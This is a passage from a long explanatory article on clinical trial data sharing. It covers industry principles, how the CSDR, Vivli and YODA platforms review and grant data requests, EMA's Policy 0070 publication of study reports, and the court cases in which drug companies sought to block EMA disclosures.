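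The 2016 survey covered how many requests companies had received or refused, but the later one did not. Independent audits of individual trials have found far less data available than the figure of 34 out of 35 suggests.

### The 2023 revision

EFPIA concluded from the second survey that the principles needed updating because they didn't cover shared platforms. The associations issued a revised version of the *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* on 21 June 2023. It lets companies use such platforms and share review boards. Boards must now include people who are "independent of the company", which partly meets Doshi's objection, though the text still sets no number and doesn't define independence. Companies may now publish a file of technical results instead of a synopsis, which loosens the promise to the public in one respect.

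The associations' answer on competitors is still "No". They raised their figure for the average cost of a new drug to $2.6 billion and described competitive use more precisely. It now covers using data in a rival's ongoing development work or in dealings with regulators outside the EU and the United States. The concern about other regulators matches the industry's old fear about countries with weak regulatory data protection.

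The journalist Peter O'Donnell considered many of the commitments unremarkable as science. He wrote in *Pharma Trade Group Giants Update Principles on Clinical Data Sharing* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023) that having to proclaim them at all indicated how far drug development was from real transparency.

In October 2023, Modi, Kichenadasse, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed much larger changes in *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*, published in *BMC Medicine*. They acknowledged that PhRMA and EFPIA members had gone further than universities, and further than the law required. But they worked from the 2013 text and did not mention the June revision, which had adopted few of the changes they wanted.

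Companies often withhold patient-level data while they continue to follow a trial's patients, sometimes for years. Modi and colleagues argued that if results are good enough for a regulator to approve a drug, continuing follow-up is no reason to withhold the data behind them. Their main proposal on patient-level data was that researchers should be able to request the data as soon as a trial has supported a drug's approval. They also wanted companies to publish a list of which trials are open to requests, with reasons for each exclusion. Companies would decide nothing else, and an independent panel would judge the proposed research.

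They would also have companies publish the full study reports behind every approval and consider releasing each trial's protocol and statistical plan within six months of enrolling the first participant.

The proposals do not mention the exclusion of competitors, but they would weaken it. A company that decided only whether a trial was eligible could no longer reject an applicant as a potential competitor, and competitors could download the full study reports like anyone else.

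The associations have not published a new text that adopts these proposals. In August 2026, EFPIA's *Sharing clinical trial information* still gave June 2023 as the date of the latest update.

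## How does a researcher get data through the shared platforms?

A researcher who wants a drug company's patient-level data usually applies through a website that several companies share. The first of these, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), grew out of GSK's 2013 request site. In January 2014 it became a joint site for GSK, Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and ViiV Healthcare, and by 2020 it had 13 companies and four research funders, according to CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020).

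Vivli, a nonprofit, opened a second platform in July 2018. PhRMA paid part of the cost, and GSK was among the first 15 members (Outsourcing-Pharma, *PhRMA-backed data sharing platform looks to engage with CROs, sponsors*, 2018). The YODA Project (Yale University Open Data Access) is older than both. Yale founded it in 2011 to release data on one product made by the device maker Medtronic, and since 2014 it has mainly handled requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials.

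Take the researcher who wants to find out whether Maria's antidepressant works in people over 50, and suppose that the drug's maker uses CSDR.

### Finding the trial

A researcher starts by searching CSDR's list of studies, which doesn't require an account. If the trial she wants is listed, she adds it to her request. If it isn't, she can send an enquiry to the company, which alone decides whether to make the trial available.

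A sponsor can stop a researcher before she has written a proposal, because each company sets its own rules on which trials to list. Novartis, for example, leaves out phase 1 trials (the first small tests in people) and trials of unapproved uses, according to its page in CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*. It doesn't share interim results, even when a regulator has approved the drug based on them, and it warns that it may be unable to supply data from trials more than ten years old. GSK still includes trials of drugs it has abandoned, as it promised in 2012.

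### The proposal and the sponsor's check

Next she submits her proposal. The review panel's secretariat checks that she has filled in every field, that her team includes a qualified statistician and that she intends to publish. If something is missing, the secretariat sends the form back.

The proposal then goes to the sponsor. CSDR's *Review of Requests* lists what sponsors generally check:

- whether the patients' consent covers the research
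- whether the data exist and can answer the question
- whether the analysis will run on the platform's software
- whether the proposal competes with the sponsor's own plans to publish

Some sponsors also check, in exceptional circumstances, for a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

GSK and Novartis both require new research to concern the medicine or disease that the original trial studied, because that is what most patients consented to. A study of the antidepressant in older people would easily meet this requirement, but a study of hay fever using the same 400 records would not.

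The check on publication plans is a bigger danger to her. It lets a company reserve a question for its own research, and one that sells an antidepressant may well be planning a paper on age. In a similar case on Vivli, a team asked several companies for trial data to study how patients' characteristics affect their response to antidepressants and to placebo. According to Vivli's record of refusals, GSK refused to share data from nine studies because the request competed with its publication plan, and Pfizer refused to share data from 16 on the grounds that the aim was commercial or litigious and the request out of scope.

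A sponsor that wants to refuse a proposal because of competition has to do so before the panel sees it. CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) calls this a veto and requires the site to publish the sponsor's justification.

### The independent review panel

CSDR's panel has a chair and three other members. Together they bring expertise in areas including statistics, clinical trials and ethics, as well as a lay perspective. They have 30 days to decide whether the research is relevant to medicine, whether the methods suit the question and whether the team is competent. They can approve the proposal, reject it, or reject it with advice on how to resubmit. If they disagree, the chair decides. The researcher can't appeal, and the sponsors can't overturn the decision.

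The panel members receive a fee for each review. Anaqua, a software company, signs their contracts on behalf of the sponsors, who have to disclose the payments. The sponsors have more influence through the order of the checks than through this arrangement. The sponsor checks each proposal first. The panel can then reject a proposal that the sponsor has passed, but it can't overturn a refusal, which it receives only "for information".

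Vivli uses the same order: a check of the form, a review by the company, then a review by a panel. According to its *IRP Charter* (2025), Vivli contracts with the panel members and pays them itself.

Yale gives companies less power. Its reviewers judge each proposal without seeing who wrote it or who is funding it. The company, which doesn't see the names either, reports whether the data are available, whether they can answer the question and whether it is already doing a similar analysis. Yale then makes the final decision. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, call this "full decision-making authority". Their group includes employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, so the account comes from the people who run the arrangement.

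The company still has some influence at Yale. It agreed with the project at the start which trials would be covered, and it knows whether it can remove identifying details and whether another company co-owns the drug and has to consent. In one case it reported that a cancer trial had not always recorded why patients failed screening, which was what the applicant wanted to study. The applicant went ahead anyway. Under CSDR's rules, the sponsor could have declined the proposal because of the missing data.

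### The data sharing agreement

Once the panel approves a researcher's proposal, her university has to sign a contract with the sponsor. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* holds her to the promises in the industry's principles and forbids her to download the data. She has to report safety concerns to regulators as well as to the sponsor.

One clause lets the sponsor use any invention from her research for free, anywhere in the world, if the invention affects the sponsor's ability to develop or sell its products. A university that hopes to earn money from patents may not like this, but CSDR warns that sponsors "do not anticipate negotiation" and that attempting it will delay access.

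The university's lawyers can therefore stop the project even after everyone else has agreed to it. At Yale, the contract is between the applicant's institution and Yale University, and no sponsor is a party to it. It too forbids commercial use and use in lawsuits, but Ross and colleagues admit that it is unclear what counts as commercial.

### Anonymisation

The sponsor now prepares the file, if it hasn't already done so for another researcher. Under its procedure, which CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details* also describes, GSK would replace Maria's patient number with a new one and delete her date of birth, but keep her age because she is under 90. It would move all the other dates in her record by the same amount, up to a year in either direction, so her side effect would still fall in the fourth week of treatment.

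GSK also deletes free text and the original wording of any side effect that has a standard term. In Maria's case, the file would keep "emotional lability" but lose any mention of suicidal thoughts, so a researcher could not discover the kind of miscoding found in Study 329. GSK warns that the changes may prevent researchers from fully replicating its results.

Some companies remove more detail from the data to protect privacy. Astellas, a Japanese company, replaces ages with age bands, according to Vivli's *Our Members*. If one band ran from 45 to 54, our researcher couldn't separate the patients over 50 from the rest, and her project would fail even though it had been approved.

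A sponsor can still withhold a trial's data if it thinks someone could identify the patients. Companies usually raise this concern earlier, when they decide which trials to list.

### The secure research environment

The researcher normally works with the data on a remote system run by the software company SAS, where she can write programs and store results but can't export the data. CSDR's *Access to Data* says sponsors won't enter her project area unless she asks for help. Access lasts 12 months, and the sponsor may extend it to 24 if the researcher can justify the extra time. GSK sometimes sends data directly to researchers when it is satisfied that the data will be secure.

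Secure systems protect patients and keep the data away from people who haven't signed the contract, but they also limit research. Ross and colleagues reported that users of Johnson & Johnson's system had trouble uploading data from other sources. Some therefore had to rely on published totals when they wanted to pool one company's trials with another's, although pooling patient-level data is one of the main reasons to request it. Others lost work when programs closed without warning. Medtronic had sent its files to approved researchers and asked for a certificate of destruction at the end. This cost less and gave researchers more freedom, but made it easier for data to leak.

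### Publication

CSDR's agreement requires the researcher to publish in a scientific journal within a year of finishing the analysis. If no journal accepts her paper, she has to disclose the results on an open platform or explain why she did not do the analysis. The sponsor receives a copy, and some sponsors ask to review the manuscript before it appears.

Yale asks for a summary of results when the contract expires, whether or not the researcher has published anything, and posts it.

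### Who decides, who pays and who holds the data

| | CSDR | Vivli | YODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a proposal | The sponsor, then the panel | The company, then the panel | Yale, after the company reports on whether the data are available |
| Who knows the applicant's identity | The sponsor and the panel | The company and the panel | Neither the company's assessors nor Yale's reviewers |
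| Who pays | Sponsors pay for the panel and the software | Vivli pays the panel; PhRMA helped to fund the launch | Johnson & Johnson licenses the secure system |
| Who holds the shared copy | SAS, on its own system | Vivli, in a secure system on Microsoft's cloud | The platform that Johnson & Johnson licenses |

CSDR is free for researchers, and Ross and colleagues reported in 2018 that YODA had never charged a fee. The companies therefore pay most of the system's costs and also control much of the access. Changing this would be hard without public money, since the companies own the files and have to pay people to prepare them.

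### What happened to 757 proposals

CSDR's *Metrics* makes it possible to follow every proposal from May 2013 to April 2024.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 757 | | |
| Passed the secretariat's and sponsor's checks | 593 | 78% | 134 withdrew or stopped replying, 24 failed a requirement, 2 posed a conflict of interest or competitive risk, 4 were pending |
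| Approved by the panel | 484 | 82% | 91 were rejected or advised to resubmit, 17 withdrew or stopped replying, 1 was pending |
| Agreement signed | 384 | 79% | 60 withdrew or stopped replying, 4 did not accept the terms, 36 were pending |
| Data ready | 374 | 97% | 7 withdrew or stopped replying, 3 were pending |
| Published | 129 | 34% | Many were still at work |

About half of all proposals led to access to data. Sponsors and the panel turned down 117 proposals, and another 218 ended before access because the researchers withdrew or stopped answering. Some of these researchers presumably lost their funding or interest. Others may have expected a refusal, because sponsors usually ask for more information before turning a proposal down, and a researcher who can't supply it may prefer to withdraw. The figures don't separate the two groups, so 117 is a minimum for the number of proposals that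 were refused or would have been.

The last row looks worse than it is because, in April 2024, 162 teams still had access to their data and CSDR expected publications from 47 projects. But 24 teams had published nothing 18 months after their access ended, and another 19 had stopped replying.

Delay may explain some of the withdrawals. For proposals submitted in 2021, the first two checks took an average of two months, the panel's review took one month and the agreement took 1.4 months. Only four of the 47 proposals in that sample had led to data access, after an average of five and a half months. The Wellcome Trust, which ran the panel's secretariat at the time, reported an average wait of 200 days in 2018 and 139 days in 2019.

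Sponsors mostly refused proposals for mundane reasons. Ten of the proposals in CSDR's *Did Not Meet Requirements* did not ask for anonymised patient-level data, the only kind the platform offers. Three needed data that the trials had never collected, and four competed with the sponsor's publication plan.

### Why so few refusals mention competition

Sponsors stopped only two of the 757 proposals over a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. That count covers only the people who applied and the trials that companies had agreed to consider, so it can't show that the companies' fears about rivals, which take up so much of their 2013 principles, hardly matter in practice.

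Much of the selection happens before a researcher submits a proposal. By September 2022 researchers had used CSDR to ask about 1,791 studies that were not on its list. Companies answered positively for 726 of them, or about 41%. The rate was 71% for GSK, 24% for Roche and 9% for Eisai, another Japanese company.

Companies rarely cite competition openly in these refusals either. CSDR lists Novartis's reasons for turning down almost 300 studies: 106 were phase 1 trials, 75 were still running, 32 concerned drugs that Novartis had passed to another company and 15 tested an unapproved use. Novartis simply declined to share in only two cases. Some of these rules have good reasons unrelated to competition; releasing data from a trial that is still running could spoil it, for instance. But phase 1 trials, unfinished trials and trials of new uses are also where a competitor could learn most about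 products that a company hasn't yet brought to market. A company that excludes them all from the start rarely needs to cite competition later. The 41% therefore measures how much the eligibility rules remove, but not how much of that is for commercial reasons.

Published conditions also discourage applications, such as those from rival companies. GSK states that it won't provide data for a commercial purpose or where there is "an actual or potential competitive risk". Unlike Novartis, it doesn't limit such refusals to exceptional cases. Eisai's page on CSDR lists competitive risk among its ordinary grounds for refusing an enquiry.

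Companies also choose how to label a refusal. Several received a Vivli request under the name Altis Labs for trials on solid tumours. Bayer refused it, citing a conflict of interest and competitive risk, while Astellas, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb refused it as out of scope.

Refusals over competition are easier to find on Vivli. By April 2026 its record had 15 entries for conflict of interest and competitive risk, six of them from AbbVie, and 16 for requests with a commercial or litigation purpose. Another 25 entries were for requests that competed with a company's plans to publish, ten of them from Boehringer Ingelheim. One request can produce several entries because each company responds separately for its own trials.

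Even so, legal obstacles are far more common in the record. More than 70 entries, over half of them from Roche, cite legal, contractual or consent provisions. Some of these may reflect a recent American rule that restricts the transfer of Americans' bulk health data to "countries of concern", such as China. GSK declines requests from people the rule covers if the file includes Americans, and warns that it may report them to the US Department of Justice. Vivli doesn't record which refusals are due to the rule.

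### Vivli's figures

By 1 October 2026 Vivli had 59 data contributors and listed 8,711 studies, almost three times as many as CSDR had in 2024. Vivli's *Metrics* gives these totals for requests:

| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests submitted | 2,233 |
| Approved | 1,054 |
| Denied | 281 |
| Withdrawn by the researcher | 865 |
| In progress | 228 |
| Revisions requested | 104 |
| Data use agreements signed | 1,099 |
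| Publications | 646 |

These categories overlap, so they don't form a second funnel. The counts for the five possible outcomes add up to 2,532, 299 more than the number of requests, and researchers have signed more agreements than Vivli has approved requests. One likely cause is that a single request can go to several companies, which may give different answers. An approval rate calculated from the first two rows (47%) would therefore be unreliable, as would any comparison with CSDR's success rate.

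The platforms' publication counts are also hard to compare. CSDR counts proposals that have led to a publication, whereas Vivli counts the publications themselves, and one proposal can lead to several.

Researchers have withdrawn three times as many requests on Vivli as companies and panels have denied, a pattern similar to CSDR's. The totals don't include the researchers' reasons for withdrawing.

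### The move from CSDR to Vivli

CSDR listed more than 3,500 studies in April 2018, a few months before Vivli opened with about 2,500. By April 2024, CSDR's list had shrunk to 3,072.

GSK, which had started CSDR, was one of the companies that left. It has sent all new requests to Vivli since 2023, and its list on CSDR ends with studies from December 2022. According to CSDR, Bayer no longer accepts requests there, and Bayer has joined Vivli. Roche, Lilly and Astellas now take requests through Vivli too. Novartis stayed longer. According to Novartis, it had 283 trials on CSDR in 2024. It then joined Vivli, and its trials now appear on both platforms. Of the 13 companies that belonged to CSDR in 2016, at least 12 have since become Vivli members or answered requests there.

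Companies may have moved to Vivli because it was more convenient for researchers. CSDR promoted itself in 2020 as a solution for researchers who had to apply to each company separately and often couldn't combine the data they received. Once there were two large platforms, a milder form of this problem returned, and each company that moved to Vivli made that platform more useful. When Novartis joined, Vivli's chief executive, Rebecca Li, said that researchers would be able to analyse Novartis's data alongside those of other members, according to Vivli's *News & Events*.

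CSDR still exists. In August 2026 it still had a page with the terms for requesting Eisai's data, and Novartis's page was still up in June. It also revised its panel's charter in February 2025, by which time an independent consultant had taken over the secretariat from the Wellcome Trust. CSDR promised to update its count of proposals every month, but the count stops in the spring of 2024, so its public figures can't show how many new proposals it still receives. The funnel covers the system's first eleven years and may be a poor guide to what an applicant can expect now.

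### Training AI models on trial data

Data-sharing contracts are written for researchers who take away a result, such as a table or a graph, and leave the records behind. An AI model trained on those records fits these contracts badly, because it may be useful long after the project ends and a company could sell it.

GSK has responded by refusing to provide data for building a model that will become the foundation of a commercial product. It also requires researchers to make the code, the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the final model and the resulting software openly available on a platform such as GitHub. Publishing a paper about the model isn't enough. ViiV Healthcare applies the same conditions, according to Vivli's *Our Members*.

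CSDR records two proposals that GSK turned down because the researchers' plans did not meet its requirement to publish the model and code in a way that allows "broad non-commercial use".

The condition requires more openness than the ordinary rules, which don't make a researcher who publishes a normal paper give away her software. It also protects GSK by preventing competitors from using its trials to build products that they alone control. GSK itself has more freedom, because CSDR's standard agreement lets a sponsor use for free any invention from the research that affects its products, and the condition doesn't stop GSK from doing so commercially.

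Publishing a model may also conflict with the purpose of a secure research environment, because a model can retain traces of the records that trained it. Vivli's *AI/ML Model Requirements* (2025) states that models researchers bring into its system must be untrained or trained only on anonymised data. Vivli's *AI ML Framework* scores each AI project for risk, and a project can get a higher risk score if it poses a competitive risk or if the applicant is a company. If a researcher trains a model on GSK's data in Vivli's system, GSK wants the model made public, but Vivli has to agree to let it leave the system.

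## What does the European Medicines Agency publish?

EMA publishes reports on trials but not the patient-level data behind them. Anyone who registers on its website can read the reports without submitting a proposal or getting a university to sign a contract. The shared platforms release patient-level data to research teams whose proposals they have approved.

EMA does this under Policy 0070, which it adopted in October 2014. People can still request other documents under the older Policy 0043.

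### Which drugs and which documents

Policy 0070 covers drugs whose makers apply to EMA for approval across the EU, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019). It excludes drugs that member states approve individually, as well as trials that independent researchers ran on an approved drug without sending EMA the results. EMA publishes the reports even when an application fails or the company withdraws it.

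The table shows what EMA would publish if the maker of Maria's antidepressant applied to it, and how long each part might be. The lengths are averages for 2025, calculated from the totals for 92 dossiers in EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025*.

| Part of the dossier | What it contains | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical overview | The company's critical discussion of the evidence | 83 pages |
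| Clinical summaries | A detailed factual summary of all the trials | 547 pages |
| Clinical study reports | The full report on each trial, with three appendices: the protocol, a blank case report form and the statistical methods | 25,884 pages |

The appendix that lists patients line by line is not among the three, so Maria's row ("emotional lability, week 4") would not appear on the website. Readers have to request such listings under Policy 0043, and EMA releases them only once they are anonymised, according to EMA (2024).

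Some details about individual patients remain in the main text of a study report. Under EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025), companies may remove the list of abnormal laboratory results, but they must keep and anonymise other lists, such as departures from the trial's plan. If the report lists the three days when Maria skipped her tablets, an anonymised version of that entry stays in.

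Companies also have to keep the case narratives, short written accounts of what happened to particular patients. EMA does not let companies routinely black out every narrative, and it expects adverse event names to stay visible. A narrative can describe an event more fully than a code does, so it might reveal the kind of miscoding found in Study 329, but only if the company wrote one about the patient and described the event accurately.

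### How a company proposes redactions

While EMA is still assessing a drug, it sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree or object. It then marks the passages it wants to black out and sends EMA the documents no later than 30 days after EMA's committee on human medicines, the CHMP, gives its opinion on the drug. EMA can take up to 84 days to review them and is due to publish them within 120 days of the opinion, according to a November 2024 EMA presentation.

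A company that wants to hide commercial information has to justify each redaction in writing. EMA holds that clinical data are in general not commercially confidential, but the policy lists exceptions that it may accept:

- advice from regulators outside the EU
- details of the company's own laboratory tests
- the reasoning behind the size of a trial, though not the size itself
- exploratory objectives, which are questions that a company studies without relying on the answers in its application

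EMA illustrates the last of these with trials of a new anti-inflammatory drug in which the company also measured the fats in patients' blood. The company wanted this information to plan future studies, and a rival who read about it could guess what the company meant to do next. Publishing an exploratory objective could also stop the company from patenting a discovery that it does not yet have enough data to claim.

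These exceptions mostly protect the company's plans and reasoning. They hardly touch the results, which fits AbbVie's own distinction between "subjective" and "objective" material.

EMA accepted very few commercial redactions at first. In the policy's first year, these redactions affected 134 of 1.3 million pages, or about 0.01%, according to *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024) by ICON, which runs trials for drug companies. The figure doesn't show how often EMA refused redactions, because it leaves out how many companies proposed. Outsiders can't work this out from the website either, because it shows a black box labelled "CCI" (commercially confidential information) without the company's justification or EMA's assessment of it.

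A company that disagrees with EMA's decision can ask the EU's General Court to block publication. In the meantime, EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages blacked out and replaces it once the court has ruled on the request.

### How companies protect patients

Companies have to anonymise the reports and explain their method in a separate document, which EMA also publishes. They can assess the risk that someone could identify a patient either qualitatively or quantitatively. A qualitative assessment rates the risk as high, medium or low, based on facts such as how rare the disease is and how many people and clinics took part. A quantitative assessment calculates the risk as a probability.

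EMA recommends that the calculated risk be no higher than 0.09, according to Parexel, another company that runs trials. An intruder would have about that chance of picking out Maria by guessing among eleven people, including her, who had the same known details.

EMA encourages quantitative methods because they are more precise and usually let companies leave more information in. Only one of the 11 dossiers it published in 2021 used a quantitative method, compared with 31 of the 92 it published in 2025. Of the other 2025 dossiers, 40 used a qualitative method, 17 combined the two, and four contained no personal data to protect.

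EMA checks whether a company has followed the guidance and applied its method consistently, but it does not formally endorse the result. Since May 2025, the guidance has also covered ongoing trials in which patients and doctors don't yet know who is getting which treatment. Companies can temporarily black out the interim results of these trials, according to EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025).

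### What readers may do with the reports

A reader who only wants to look at the reports on screen can register with little more than an email address. Downloading them requires proof of identity, such as a passport number, and an address in the EU. People elsewhere can use a third party in the EU, who must then follow the terms of use.

All readers must promise not to identify patients, make "unfair commercial use" of the reports or use them to get a drug approved anywhere in the world. The terms do not define "unfair", and EMA accepts no responsibility for readers' behaviour. The company that wrote a report can enforce the terms itself.

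Rival companies can register too. EMA includes the drug industry in its intended audience and argues that drug developers should be able to learn from one another's successes and failures. It therefore gives researchers, the public and competitors the same text and relies on the terms of use to prevent abuse. Under the drug companies' 2013 principles, by contrast, a company could refuse to give competitors any access.

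EMA also dropped the advance review of analysis plans that Eichler and other regulators had wanted. It expects people who re-analyse the reports to publish their work, and it encourages them to send it a copy before publication if they find a safety problem. But it concedes that it can't guarantee the quality of analyses under "a truly open approach".

### Suspension and restart

| Date | Event |
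|---|---|
| October 2014 | EMA adopts Policy 0070 |
| January 2015 | The policy starts to apply to applications for new drugs |
| July 2015 | It starts to apply to new uses and new versions of approved drugs |
| October 2016 | EMA publishes the first reports |
| December 2018 | EMA suspends publication |
| 2020 | EMA resumes publication for COVID-19 medicines only |
| September 2023 | EMA restarts the policy for drugs with a new active substance |
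| May 2025 | EMA extends it to most other new drugs and to new uses and versions of approved ones |

EMA's policy applied to applications from 2015, but the agency put nothing online until 20 October 2016, so sources give different starting dates. The website opened with more than 100 clinical reports, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. In the first year, EMA published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines.

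EMA suspended publication because of Brexit, which forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, according to *Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024). The legal news site Mondaq also blames COVID-19, which may have prolonged the suspension but can't have caused it, since the pandemic began more than a year after the suspension.

EMA made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments by publishing the data from every kind of application for them. Companies were submitting results piece by piece under accelerated procedures, and the normal rules would have left much of this evidence unpublished. EMA plans to do the same in future health emergencies.

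When EMA restarted the policy in September 2023, it also changed the deadline. It had previously aimed to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's final decision on a drug, and it now counts 120 days from the CHMP's opinion. EMA's overview page still gives the old deadline, along with a planned date of April 2025 for the wider scope. According to the newer questions and answers, from July 2025, the wider scope applies to opinions from May 2025 onwards, so the first of those dossiers were due in September 2025.

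The scope of publication is wider than in 2023 but in one respect narrower than at the start. The first year's dossiers included some for generic drugs and biosimilars, which are close copies of biologics. EMA's management board excluded both in December 2024, along with "hybrid" drugs, which rely partly on another company's trials.

The suspension also left a backlog of more than 1,800 applications whose reports EMA had not published. In November 2024 it proposed to publish the reports only on request, because working through the whole list would take too many staff. Requesters could face a long wait, since EMA closed 475 requests for documents in 2025 and had not yet started on another 421.

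### How much EMA publishes now

EMA published 5,370 documents in 2025, totaling 2,439,274 pages. That is almost twice as many pages as in the first year and nearly 12 times the 207,730 pages it released on request in 2025.

Of the 92 dossiers, 49 were first applications for a drug, and the rest mostly concerned new uses. EMA recommended 104 new medicines for approval in the same year, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). Comparing 49 with 104 doesn't show what share of new medicines EMA publishes reports on, because some of the 104 may have been generics or biosimilars, and reports on drugs recommended late in the year were not due until 2026.

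Canada's drug regulator, Health Canada, has a similar programme called Public Release of Clinical Information. Companies use the same form to explain their anonymisation to both regulators. In a joint pilot, one regulator reviews a company's redactions and both then publish the reports. The pilot applies to drugs that both regulators assess at the same time, using mostly the same documents. If a company proposes further commercial redactions in documents that only one regulator requires, that regulator reviews them separately.

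### The missing second phase

EMA originally planned to publish study reports in the first phase of Policy 0070 and find a way to make patient-level data available in the second. It had not begun the second phase by October 2024, when it wrote that it would consider that phase only "at a later stage". Its publication figures for 2025 cover only overviews, summaries and study reports.

EMA calls the restart of September 2023 "Step 1" and the extension of May 2025 "Step 2". Both steps concern reports only, so Step 2 is not the second phase, though the names are easy to confuse and Mondaq calls both steps phases.

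In its 2024 paper, EMA did not explain the delay. Under the policy, though, it first had to decide how companies would submit patient-level data for its own scientific review, and then who could have access and on what terms. It also promised a public consultation. Its main worry was privacy, since new ways of searching and linking databases could make patients easier to identify.

EMA also promised not to ask companies for patient-level data just to publish them, so the second phase depended on whether EMA needed the data for its own work. It has mostly managed without them. Companies normally send it summaries, or lists of patients in PDF files, which are hard to analyse by computer. The suspension and the backlog probably made a second phase less likely too, though EMA has not said so.

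### EMA's pilot with raw data

EMA is now testing whether it should analyse patient-level data itself, in a pilot it announced in July 2022 and started that September. Companies take part voluntarily, although EMA may legally ask them for such data at any time, as Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations* pointed out.

Companies in the pilot send structured electronic files instead of PDFs. EMA could use such a file to check for itself whether Maria's antidepressant works in people over 50. Assessors can also use the files to study how the amount of drug in the body relates to its effects, or to choose which clinics to inspect.

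*Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) counts ten applications in the pilot by June 2025, four of them for cancer drugs. EMA hopes the files will help it understand trials better and ask companies fewer questions, and Psarelli reported that the early results supported this. EMA has since called the pilot successful in a workplan. But ten applications are a small sample, and companies with well-organised data were probably more willing to volunteer. EMA has extended the pilot until further notice.

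EMA does not publish the files, and it refuses requests for them while it is assessing the drug. After that, the ordinary rules on access to documents apply, and EMA would anonymise any patient-level data before releasing them.

The pilot could still affect the missing second phase, because if EMA starts collecting these files routinely, it will have met the policy's first condition and will hold data it could publish. It would still have to decide who may see the data. EMA is preparing for possible routine use under a new EU law on medicines, which Psarelli expected to take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

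## Can a rival company obtain the data?

A rival company can usually obtain another company's trial reports from EMA, because EU law gives competitors the same right to an agency's documents as universities or newspapers. It can rarely obtain patient-level data, but from 2031 a new EU law will let companies apply for data from their competitors' trials. In the United States, the FDA holds much more patient-level data than EMA but releases very little of it to anyone.

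In 2013, drug companies promised to share trial data, but not with competitors. This exclusion was only the companies' own rule, and two of them were already in court that year to stop the EMA from releasing their trial documents.

### The AbbVie and InterMune cases

In January 2013 EMA decided to release documents from the approval files of two drugs. One was Humira, AbbVie's treatment for rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease, then the world's best-selling medicine. The other was Esbriet, a treatment for lung scarring and the only product sold by the Californian company InterMune. Both companies asked the EU's General Court to annul EMA's decisions. Nobody had challenged Policy 0043 in court before, although EMA had released 1.9 million pages in response to 613 requests, according to Chemistry World's *Abbvie and Intermune sue the European Medicines Agency*.

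BioCentury's *AbbVie drops suits against EMA* describes the Humira documents as raw patient-level data, which is probably loose wording. The law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis of the case, *Publication of and access to clinical-trial data* (2013), calls them clinical study reports, whose appendices usually list individual patients.

EMA had received two requests for the Humira documents, one from the Belgian drug company UCB, according to GaBI Online's *Pharma companies sue EMA to block release of data*. UCB sold a competing drug.

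Sources disagree about who requested the Esbriet documents. CHEManager's *Court Stops EU Regulator Releasing Drug Company Data* attributes the request to academic researchers. But Fitzhugh's *Drug Companies Sue EMA over Trials Data* quotes InterMune's spokesman as saying that EMA had decided to disclose them "to a competitor", and Arnold & Porter's *Interim relief granted in challenge to EMA's decision* (2013) also calls the requester a competitor. The requester is much more likely to have been a competitor. InterMune had a reason to stress the commercial threat, but it was a party to the case, and EMA could easily have corrected a false statement. None of these accounts names the competitor.

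PhRMA, EFPIA and three other trade associations got permission to support AbbVie in court against EMA. EMA had objected to most of them, pointing out that some members of three of the associations had themselves asked it for similar information about rival companies' drugs. The General Court (2013) replied that an association does not have to show that all its members agree with it.

EMA rejected the industry's claim that its releases mainly served drug companies. Its spokesman, Martin Harvey-Allchurch, told Chemistry World that the agency released broadly similar quantities of documents to the media, academics and industry. Even if that is true, it doesn't show who made the most requests, which was EFPIA's point in arguing that the documents were commercially valuable.

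### How the two cases ended

On 25 April 2013 the president of the General Court ordered EMA to withhold the documents until the court had ruled on the main cases. If EMA released them before then, a later victory would be worthless to AbbVie and InterMune, whereas withholding them would only make the requesters wait. According to Taylor Wessing, he also criticised EMA in the Esbriet case for "an inflexible, purely mechanical policy approach of complete disclosure".

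EMA appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set both orders aside later that year. The update to Taylor Wessing's *Publication of and access to clinical-trial data* explains that a company can't get such an order simply by claiming that disclosure would violate its fundamental rights. The company has to show that serious and irreparable harm is likely in its own case. The Court of Justice accepted that releasing the Esbriet documents could cause such harm, so it sent that case back for the General Court to examine the evidence.

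AbbVie withdrew its two lawsuits in 2014 after it and EMA agreed on what to black out. In its own case against EMA, InterMune gave up only its request for a new interim order and still wanted the court to prohibit disclosure, according to Murray's *A surprising development in the case of InterMune vs the EMA* (2014). Pharmafile's *InterMune drops EMA lawsuit over data release* (2014) reported in June that the case was over, but an order by the General Court (2014) confirms that the main case was still open on 17 July. It later ended in a settlement too, according to Röttger-Wirtz's *The EMA Access to Documents Policy put to Trial* (2018).

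Because AbbVie settled, the General Court never decided whether EMA could give the reports to a rival. The settlement suggests that AbbVie could accept disclosure once EMA had removed certain passages, though the company may also have feared losing.

The Conversation's *Maker of world's best-selling drug uses legal action to keep data secret* argued that AbbVie's real aim was to deter EMA from approving cheap copies of biologics. Its main evidence, the timing of the lawsuit, is weak. It also reported a more useful remark by EFPIA's Richard Bergström, who said companies become "extra sensitive" when South Korean or Chinese firms are trying to copy their technology. EU courts would soon have to decide whether a fear of being copied was enough to keep a report secret.

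### The claim that whole reports are confidential

Three more companies sued EMA in 2015, and this time the cases went to judgment. In each of them, a competitor had asked for the documents:

- PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a clinical study report on Translarna, its drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy.
- MSD Animal Health and its sister company Intervet wanted to protect toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for pets.
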